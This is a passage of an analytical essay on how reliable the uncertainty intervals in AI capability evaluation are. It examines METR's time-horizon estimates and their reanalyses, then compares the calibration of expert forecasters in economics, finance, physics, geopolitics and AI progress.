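The decisive test would be to build intervals from the gains recorded up to some date and check whether they contain later gains, including those from methods that did not yet exist. If nominal 90% intervals contained close to 90% of later gains through several such changes of method, the sceptics would have to concede part of their argument. The record would need to cover many methods as well as many models, because the gains that one new scaffold brings to 20 old models are not independent.

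## Re-measurement of METR's time horizons

Evaluators rarely publish an interval for a capability and then measure it again. METR has done both with its time horizons. It has estimated horizons for more than 30 models, rebuilt part of its task suite and corrected a mistake in its statistics. It also publishes enough data for outsiders to redo the calculation, and several have. METR's time horizons are therefore the best available check on whether published intervals are reliable.

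### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Models usually finish much faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work unattended for 12 hours.

METR measures a task's length by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it, then taking the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. The suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A model typically attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

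METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in which the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a task with human time *t*,

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls with length. An 80% success rate requires (*t* ÷ *h*)^β to equal ¼, so

80% horizon = *h* × (¼)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates imply a 50% horizon *h* of about 12 hours and a slope β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is then only about 1 hour 11 minutes. Because the slope is so shallow, the model still has a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

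The fit weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as three tasks. METR calculates the interval with a three-layer bootstrap, which resamples the families, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task. It fits a new curve to each resample, repeats this many times, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. The interval is for new tasks of the same kind, the second of the four targets, and does not account for uncertainty in the human times or the shape of the curve.

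Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, complains that readers overstate the precision of METR's time horizon estimates. The intervals have usually extended by a factor of about two on either side of the estimate. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

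### Running out of long tasks

The intervals changed a great deal over the next five months:

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 | 1.8 to 20.4 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new suite | January 2026 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 | 6 to 98 | 6.8 |
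| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | March 2026 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | – |

The upper limits are so high because of saturation. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If a model solves most of the long tasks too, METR never sees the model's success rate fall well below 50%, and has to infer the crossing point from the slope of the curve on shorter tasks. With a slope of 0.6, a 12-hour horizon implies a 37% success rate on 30-hour tasks, and a 66-hour horizon implies 62%. METR can't reliably distinguish those two rates with only a handful of tasks of that length.

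The suite has no tasks between 30 and 66 hours long, so the top of the corrected interval for Opus 4.6 is an extrapolation. The bottom of the interval has better support. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally but takes the jump from Opus 4.5 seriously.

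In January METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which almost halved the ratio of the upper limit to the estimate for Opus 4.5. About a month later, the interval for Opus 4.6 was wider than any before it. By May, METR had put a notice on its dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The interval for the early Mythos is narrower relative to the estimate than the one for Opus 4.6, but this doesn't show that METR measured Mythos more precisely, because most of the interval lies above 16 hours.

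The correction in March removed a penalty in the fitting code that had kept the curves too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The bootstrap couldn't have revealed this, because it applied the same penalty to every resample. The corrected estimate of 12 hours is well inside the first interval, but only because METR had so few long tasks that the interval was very wide. A suite with thousands of tasks would have given a narrower interval, and the same 20% error could have put the true value outside it.

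### The January suite change as a coverage test

When METR changed its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models. It listed old and new estimates side by side for seven of them, which allows a small test of coverage (horizons in minutes):

| Model | Old estimate and 95% interval | New estimate | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 | Yes |
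| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 | Yes |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 | No |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 | Yes |

The observed rate, six out of seven, is 86%. The expected rate is also about 86%, rather than 95%, for an old suite of 170 tasks and a completely new one of 228, because the repeat measurement has its own error. At first sight, the intervals did about as well as they could have.

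But METR kept 155 of the old suite's 170 tasks and added 73. If every task were equally informative and the 155 results had carried over unchanged, the old intervals should have contained the new estimates about 99.8% of the time. METR also edited 53 tasks, and counting all of those as new lowers the expected rate to about 97%. Even an interval that was much too narrow could have contained the new estimate most of the time, so the six successes are weak evidence that the intervals were wide enough. The one failure is slightly more than we would expect given the overlap.

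These seven results are not independent, since all the models took the same new tasks. The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell, by 57% and 35%, while those for all five newer models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It also switched test platforms at the same time, but attributes only a small share of the changes to that. Resampling the old tasks can show how much an estimate depends on which of them happened to be in the suite, but not the effect of a change in how people choose tasks.

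For models released since 2023, the change also lowered METR's estimate of the horizon doubling time from 165 days to 131. The new estimate is just inside the old interval, which ran from 129 to 211 days.

### Other reasonable analyses

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026), a research note for METR, tests choices that the bootstrap holds fixed. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When Barry edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

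Barry then tried alternatives, including curves with thicker tails, a built-in failure rate of 0.5% on easy tasks, and methods that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Barry also tested the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes.

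A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, so developers could have trained on those tasks. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from the five AI research tasks in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and the model does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how noisy an estimate becomes when it depends on so few tasks.

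Barry worries most about noise in the human times. About 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam are likely to have been lucky. This inflates the measured horizon of any model whose horizon is near the top of the suite's range.

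Correcting for the noise is difficult because nobody has noise-free times. Barry used a method called SIMEX, which adds more noise in steps, records how the estimate changes, and extends that pattern back to zero noise. This cut the Opus 4.6 horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The pattern was very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Barry can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. A cruder correction, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

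Barry concludes that estimates generally stay inside METR's intervals under reasonable analysis choices, and they do when each choice is changed separately. When the analysis uses only private tasks and also corrects for noise, four different curves put Opus 4.6's time horizon between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, close to the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours (about 5 hours 18 minutes). This is something of a worst case, since the bootstrap already allows for losing a few influential tasks. Still, most of Barry's changes lower the 50% horizon, which suggests that the interval is both too high and missing some sources of uncertainty. They mostly raise the 80% horizon, which should worry an evaluator more, since underestimating is the dangerous mistake.

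### A bend in the curve

METR's method assumes that making a task ten times longer adds the same amount of difficulty whatever its original length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty depends on the time a task takes humans, using one flexible curve shared by all 26 models. The curve rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 3-minute one, so a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

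They compared two versions of their approach with Barry's shared-slope curve by fitting each to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Both versions scored better than Barry's curve on all 12 measures, which were proper scoring rules with different task weightings. The advantage came largely from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance.

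Some of the new estimates for those six models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. This is more serious than a miss caused by an unlucky choice of tasks, because Nguyen and Fithian used METR's own data. As with Bryant and Liu's scaling curves, the bootstrap intervals did not include the error from fitting a curve with the wrong shape. The flat stretch may also help explain January's one miss. Where difficulty barely changes with task length, a small change in success rate moves the 50% point a long way. GPT-4 (1106) was in that stretch both times, at 8.5 minutes and then 3.6.

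For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the finding barely changes current estimates. It does suggest caution about longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 30 hours or has another flat stretch.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that 83% of the time, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all passed or all failed. The shared-slope curve predicts about 60%, because it treats tasks of the same length as equally difficult and attempts as independent. Similarly, METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's bootstrap allows for this pattern by resampling whole tasks and families, which is a major strength of its intervals.

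### The disputed 80% horizon

Differences between tasks of the same length matter most at high success rates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) uses a Bayesian model that gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the value that its length predicts. An "80% horizon" can then mean either the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty or the length at which it solves 80% of tasks picked at random. The two definitions agree at 50% but not at 80%, where an unusually easy task can add at most 20 points to the success rate and an unusually hard one can remove up to 80.

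Moss estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 21 minutes under the first definition and about 48 seconds under the second. METR had reported about 15 minutes, which Moss considered too high by roughly an order of magnitude.

Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, hard and easy, so its figure already comes close to the second definition. Moss conceded that it was wrong to equate METR's figure with the first. A statistician who works with METR then described another Bayesian model, which also used the second definition and gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading models. The statistician guessed that Moss had included tasks whose human times were only estimates, so that bad estimates looked like real differences in difficulty.

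Two Bayesian reanalyses of similar data disagree widely on the 80% horizon. One puts it at about a fifteenth of METR's figure and the other at about double. Sampling error explains almost none of this difference. The statistician's explanation is plausible, but until somebody models the human times properly, an interval around an 80% horizon describes only a small part of the uncertainty. Moss acknowledges that the reanalysis's intervals are too narrow because it treats human times as known.

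Moss's doubling time was much less controversial, at 4.3 months with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's.

### Errors in the human times

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the pseudonymous forum contributor ErnestScribbler redid METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The new analysis allowed for tasks with few successful human attempts, tasks with none, and attempts that failed. Including this uncertainty widened the models' intervals by 14%. Although this increase is small, the extra error, if independent of the rest, is a little over half as large as the error METR already reports.

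Errors that all point the same way can shift every horizon together. If METR's testers as a group were slower or faster than the intended professional by as much as individuals typically differ, the shift would be a factor of 2.3. That is as large as the distance from METR's estimate to one end of its usual interval.

The direction of any such error is hard to guess. METR ignores failed human attempts, though someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Counting these attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of Barry's corrections lowered them. Kwa defends leaving them out, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. METR's testers also lacked an employee's background knowledge, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long the same work takes in a real job.

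Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times are twice what they should be, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between this year's model and last year's stays the same. Only proportional errors that vary with task length could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which the public data can't test. They would finish sooner, making long tasks look shorter than they are and recent progress look slower.

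### The November 2026 update

METR released a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

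Longer tasks allow a better test of the intervals' coverage. Claude Opus 4.6 is the obvious model to check. Its new estimate should fall between 5.3 and 66 hours if the March interval was sound. Faisal's account gives no new figures for the older models, so it doesn't show whether their intervals held. An estimate inside the Opus 4.6 interval would be only modest evidence that the interval was sound, because its upper limit is more than 12 times the lower one. A developer could have been wrong about the model's time horizon by a factor of four and still been within that range.

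Faisal also reports that human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. METR was already moving toward estimates in the January suite, where people completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. If researchers overestimate the length of week-long tasks by 50%, models' horizons in that range will appear 50% too long, and a bootstrap over tasks won't reveal the error. METR may therefore have replaced some extrapolation beyond its longest tasks with guesswork about how long those tasks take. This is probably an improvement, because researchers can observe whether a model succeeds at a week-long task, and someone can time the task later.

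This method does not work at all for the open-ended tasks, because there are only a few of them and a person has to mark the results. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

### Is the choice of tasks the largest error?

Barry thinks so, and METR's intervals do include it, typically extending a factor of two in each direction. Rough arithmetic supports Barry on the statistical choices. These errors multiply the horizon, so they combine on a logarithmic scale. Adding an independent factor of 1.5 for the choice of curve widens a factor of two only to about 2.2, but adding the factor of 2.3 from a shared error in human times widens it to about three. An interval of 6 to 24 hours around a 12-hour estimate would then become roughly 4 to 36 hours. METR's bootstrap does not account for an error of that size, and how likely one is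 remains a matter of judgement.

One commenter on the forum post *how to game the metr plot* thought the interval for Opus 4.5 showed there was too little data for reliable conclusions, which is roughly right for a single model. Kwa argues that the horizons of the models on the chart differ by a factor of thousands, so METR can estimate the trend well even if each point is off by a factor of two. This argument is convincing for the trend but less reassuring for safety decisions, which usually depend on whether one particular new model has crossed a threshold, because METR tends to measure the newest model worst.

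Other critics object more to the measure itself than to the width of its intervals. In a discussion on the news site Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that similar trends on other benchmarks do little to corroborate METR's, because many of those benchmarks also rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans, and AI companies train hard for all of them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on the work that OpenAI and Google give their models internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those in the internal data.

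METR's published intervals are all far too narrow to cover a gap like that, but they were not meant to. Unlike the company work, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading. Kwa acknowledges gaps of the same size between kinds of task, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Naam's figures are therefore a good reason not to read METR's horizon as a forecast of performance at work, but they are not evidence either way about whether METR's intervals cover the horizon on new tasks of the same kind.

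In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the most fundamental version of the complaint, that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as temperature does. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a clear example. However, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly. So METR's chart may rank models well even where its values in minutes are misleading. For setting a threshold, a reliable ranking matters more than equal units, provided somebody can say where on the scale the danger begins.

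Even the ranking could become unclear for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a month-long software project usually splits into pieces that several people could do in parallel, whereas an hour of debugging doesn't. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same logic many year-long projects may be collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead. That would change the quantity being estimated, so the intervals published so far would not apply to it.

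## The record of expert forecasters

Nobody can calculate how much a model will gain from tools that don't exist yet, or how far METR's human times are from the truth. An evaluator who wants to allow for these errors has to ask somebody for a range. Experts have given ranges for inflation, stock prices and physical constants for decades, and researchers have checked many of them against later data.

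Studies usually find that people's ranges are too narrow, a fault called overprecision that language models also show as forecasters. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) reports that people's 90% intervals can contain the truth as little as half the time. Overprecision is different from optimism, because people can also be too certain that they did badly. Moore and Healy (2008) give the example of people who are at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, when 20% of them scored above 5.

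### Economists on growth and inflation

The longest record comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and is now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Every quarter it asks economists to divide 100% probability among a list of ranges, such as growth of 0% to 1% or 1% to 2%.

Campbell and Moore (2024), in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, analysed 16,559 forecasts from the survey. On average, the economists were 53% sure that the outcome would land in the range they favoured, but it did so only 23% of the time (28% in an earlier version of the paper). Forecasters who were 100% sure were right only two-thirds of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024).

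The economists were more confident than their 23% hit rate justified. Narrow ranges will often miss, and an economist who claimed 23% confidence would have been perfectly calibrated. If the economists' beliefs were bell-shaped and centred on the favoured range, the gap between their confidence and their hit rate means that their errors were typically about 2.5 times as large as they expected. A 90% interval from the same people would then contain the outcome about half the time, which matches the worst results that Soll and colleagues mention.

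The economists' errors showed little consistent optimism or pessimism. More experienced forecasters were right more often, but they were also more confident, so experience didn't reduce overconfidence.

Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post by the New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro, reports more favorable results from the same survey. Del Negro and two co-authors fitted a smooth distribution to each economist's answers from 1982 to 2022, then divided the squared forecast error by the variance of that distribution. The ratio should average 1. For both growth and inflation, it was between 2 and 4 for forecasts one to two years ahead. It was below 1 for forecasts less than a year ahead, so at that range the economists were, if anything, too cautious.

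If forecast errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval contains the outcome about 76% of the time when the ratio is 2, and about 59% of the time when it is 4. The evidence for long horizons is weaker than it looks from those figures, because a single recession can make all the forecasters wrong at once. For growth, the ratio was clearly above 1 only at horizons longer than six quarters, and for inflation it was never clearly above 1.

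The two analyses probably disagree partly because they use different methods. The highest probability an economist assigns to any range will sometimes be too high by chance, so judging economists on that range exaggerates their overprecision. Del Negro also warns that the choice of fitted curve matters a lot at long horizons. Both analyses give reason to distrust forecasts made a year or more ahead, which is about how far ahead people try to forecast dangerous capabilities.

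### Finance chiefs and physicists

Stock returns are harder to predict than growth, and forecasters' ranges for them are worse. Don Moore, the Berkeley psychologist who worked on several of these studies, describes research in which finance chiefs gave 80% ranges for the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Returns fell inside the ranges less than a third of the time. If the errors were bell-shaped, the ranges would have had to be about three times as wide to contain 80% of returns.

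Physicists have also been overconfident, even when measuring quantities that don't change. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared published error bars for constants such as the speed of light with later, more precise values, and found that the error bars had been too narrow. In the Center for Open Science's *Q&A with Researcher Don Moore* (2025), Moore describes newer work with Mitchell Chan that also finds published estimates of physical constants too precise.

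A physicist's error estimate is the closest parallel to an interval on a capability test. The physicist can calculate the random error from repeated readings, but has to guess at the effect of any flaw in the apparatus that nobody has noticed. An evaluator with 40 tasks and one scaffold also has to guess at unnoticed flaws in the test, and has had much less time to find them.

### The forecasters who were nearly right

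The best counterexample is a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years on 344 questions. A typical question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date.

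On average the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were overconfident by about 2 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3), compared with an average of 9 in an earlier literature review. The analysis leaves out the "superforecasters", the most accurate volunteers, in the years after the organisers had picked them out, so the result doesn't depend on a few exceptional forecasters.

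The volunteers were least reliable when they were most certain. They said they were 100% sure in 7.8% of forecasts, and those came true 84% of the time. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. This matters to regulators because a safety claim is usually a claim to be nearly certain.

Feedback may not explain why the volunteers did so much better than the economists. The organisers scored every forecast with a proper scoring rule and published rankings. Moore and colleagues suspect that this mattered, but their data don't show it. The volunteers were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. The economists also get feedback, since they find out every quarter how far off their forecasts were.

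Training helped, but volunteers who worked alone without any training were only 4.3 points overconfident, so it can't be the main reason.

The type of question probably matters more. About two-thirds of the questions had only two possible answers. A forecaster who knows nothing about such a question can say 50% and be perfectly calibrated, but has no equally easy way to give a 90% range for a number. The 2-point figure therefore can't be compared directly with the finance chiefs' 47-point shortfall.

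The questions were also short-term, staying open for 114 days on average, and the volunteers could change their forecasts at any time. Del Negro found no overconfidence over that time span either. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which political experts were 12% overconfident on average. Their overconfidence was more than 20% for long-term outcomes in their own field, but only about 3% for short-term outcomes outside it.

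Forecasts of the best model's score on a fixed benchmark in four months share some of these good conditions. The outcome is clear and comes soon, and forecasters can update as new models appear. Few of the conditions hold for forecasts of the year in which a model will be able to help a novice make a pathogen. These forecasts are long-term and hard to settle, and they often come from people with a public position to defend, whereas the volunteers had little to gain from a bold claim.

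A forecast of AI progress is very often a trend line through a scatterplot, and capability forecasters also disagree about which trend to extend. Little, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision*, showed people a scatterplot and asked them to predict new points and state their uncertainty. People's stated uncertainty responded more to doubt within a given model of the data than to doubt about which model was right. In the economists' survey, forecasts were more overprecise on the problems where forecasters disagreed more.

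### Forecasts of AI progress

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, domain experts gave probabilities of only 21% to 44% to the results that AI models later achieved on three benchmarks. No single forecast was terrible, since things with a 21% chance should happen one time in five. But all three results happened because AI improved faster than the experts expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to three. They are better evidence that the experts' central guesses were too low than that their ranges were too narrow.

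In a 2025 study of biology forecasts, most of the experts expected AI to reach a particular biology capability around 2030 or later, but AI models had already reached it. The research group Epoch AI describes the study's biology experts and superforecasters as drastically underestimating how much AI would help people. Because these experts were wrong about the present, a wider range of dates would have contained the right answer only if it allowed for AI already having the capability.

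The best data on ranges come from a survey that the AI Digest, a website, ran for the year 2025. Its 421 participants were mostly people with up to five years' experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Some of them gave 80% ranges as well as single forecasts. Epoch AI published the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held |
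|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Across these five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result. That is almost exactly the rate expected of honest 80% ranges, and far better than the finance chiefs' rate.

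There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been the more careful ones. The table contains hundreds of ranges but only five outcomes. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the 85.8% for OSWorld was probably calculated with the lower figure. On FrontierMath, many participants answered after OpenAI had announced a score of about 24%, which happened while the survey was still open. The median forecast was far too low before that announcement and slightly too high afterwards.

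The participants did worse on some of the questions most relevant to dangerous capabilities. Their median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Based on explanations from a few dozen participants, Epoch AI thinks that some didn't extend the existing trend and that others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. The second mistake concerns reporting rather than model capabilities, and a question about a test run by an outside evaluator would have avoided it.

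The median participant also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during the year, which it did. Many doubted that models could give novices meaningful help. Participants did better on hacking and autonomy, giving 60% and 65% chances that the ratings would rise from low to medium, and both did. Their worst ranges were for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, the result was $30.4 billion, and 57.7% of the 80% ranges contained the actual figure.

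### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The forecast had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

The leading model then was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 5 hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, a rate that would bring them to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a few hours in case the trend had sped up. Going from 5 hours to 40 in a year takes three doublings, so Cotra gave about a 20% chance to a doubling time shorter than four months.

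Cotra abandoned the forecast within weeks, after METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra calls the forecast much too conservative and guesses that the horizon will be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anybody can measure it.

The range looks narrow even without hindsight. Cotra gave a 60% probability to 15 to 40 hours, which spans a factor of 2.7. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 at the time ran from 1.8 to 20.4 hours, and narrowing it to 60% on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of about 2.8. So Cotra was about as sure of the horizon a year ahead as METR was of the horizon that day. This comparison is a little unfair, because Cotra was forecasting METR's estimate, and successive estimates share many tasks and therefore some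 error.

The interval score can grade the forecast. For a 60% range, the penalty is 5 times the size of the miss. On a natural logarithmic scale the width is ln(40 ÷ 15), or 0.98, and lower scores are better:

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Cotra's score | Score for a range of 10 to 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.98 | 2.30 |
| 40 hours | 0.98 | 2.30 |
| 50 hours | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| 80 hours | 4.45 | 2.30 |
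| 100 hours | 5.56 | 2.30 |

The latest measurement is METR's November update, which according to Faisal puts the time horizon of recent models at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the result is exactly at the top of Cotra's range and the score is 0.98. The original median of 24 hours would also be closer than the revised figure of 100 hours, since 40 is 1.7 times 24 and 100 is 2.5 times 40. The revised figure is closer only if the horizon is above 49 hours.

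The time horizon could easily be above 49 hours. "About a working week" is a rough description, and METR's usual uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction would give a range of 20 to 80 hours and a score from 0.98 to 4.45. Newer models have appeared, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is growth of about 21% a month. METR has also changed its tasks since January. A narrow hit and a narrow miss both remain plausible, and neither would be strong evidence about Cotra's calibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 60% ranges miss two times in five.

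### Widening by past error

If experts' ranges are too narrow, the simplest remedy is to stretch them, as conformal prediction does with a record of past errors. Suppose an expert gives a 90% range of 25% to 45% for a re-test of the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks. The widening depends on whose record the evaluator uses:

| Record | Multiply the width by | Widened range |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey, five AI benchmarks | 1 | 25% to 45% |
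| Economists, one to two years ahead (Del Negro) | 1.4 to 2 | 21% to 49%, or 15% to 55% |
| Economists, all forecasts (Campbell and Moore) | 2.5 | 10% to 60% |
| Finance chiefs | 3 | 5% to 65% |

The danger threshold is 50%, so the answer depends on which record the evaluator uses. The survey is the closest in subject, but it covers five outcomes from one year. An evaluator who uses the finance chiefs' factor assumes that AI scores are as unpredictable as the stock market.

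Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, tested a correction on the European Central Bank's survey of economists from 2001 to 2017. With *C* ranges to choose from, they adjust the odds on an outcome (its probability divided by the probability of everything else):

(*C* − 1) × new odds = ((*C* − 1) × old odds)^γ.

A γ below 1 makes the forecast less certain by pulling probabilities towards 1 ÷ *C*, while a γ above 1 makes it more certain. In one example, an economist in 2001 put 50% on one range for inflation and 30% on the next range up, and the outcome was in the higher range. A γ of 0.62 cut the forecast's penalty from 0.112 to 0.062.

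But Han and Budescu chose that γ after they knew the outcome, which almost guaranteed a better score. The variation in the best γ is more useful. The median was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment, with a wide scatter around each. Many forecasts would have scored better if they had been more certain. That is partly luck, since any forecast that happens to be right would have scored better with more certainty, but it means one fixed correction would have improved some of these economists' scores and worsened others.

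### Averaging forecasters

Averaging can mean two quite different things. Suppose three experts each give a 90% range of plus or minus 10 points for the re-test, centred on 25%, 35% and 45%. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 25% to 45%, which is as certain as any one of them, although they plainly disagree. Averaging their probabilities keeps the disagreement, because

variance of the average forecast = average variance + variance of the centres.

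With bell-shaped beliefs, this gives an interval of about 18% to 52%. The extra width appears where experts disagree, which is where Little and colleagues found individual forecasts to be most overprecise.

Averaging also improves the central guess when forecasters err in different directions, as the American economists did. *Forecasting Social Science* covers 53,298 forecasts of the results of social science studies and finds that the average forecast is quite predictive. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, which is a reason for a panel to include people with good forecasting records as well as virologists or hackers.

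Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares. Forecasters in the same data overestimated the effects of the treatments on average, and the median forecast of a large group missed by 20 points on Cybench. Averaging can also make forecasts too cautious. Han and Budescu describe work on the geopolitical tournament in which pushing averaged yes-or-no forecasts towards 0% or 100% made them more accurate. One explanation is that each person is cautious because they lack information that someone else in the group has.

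### Training

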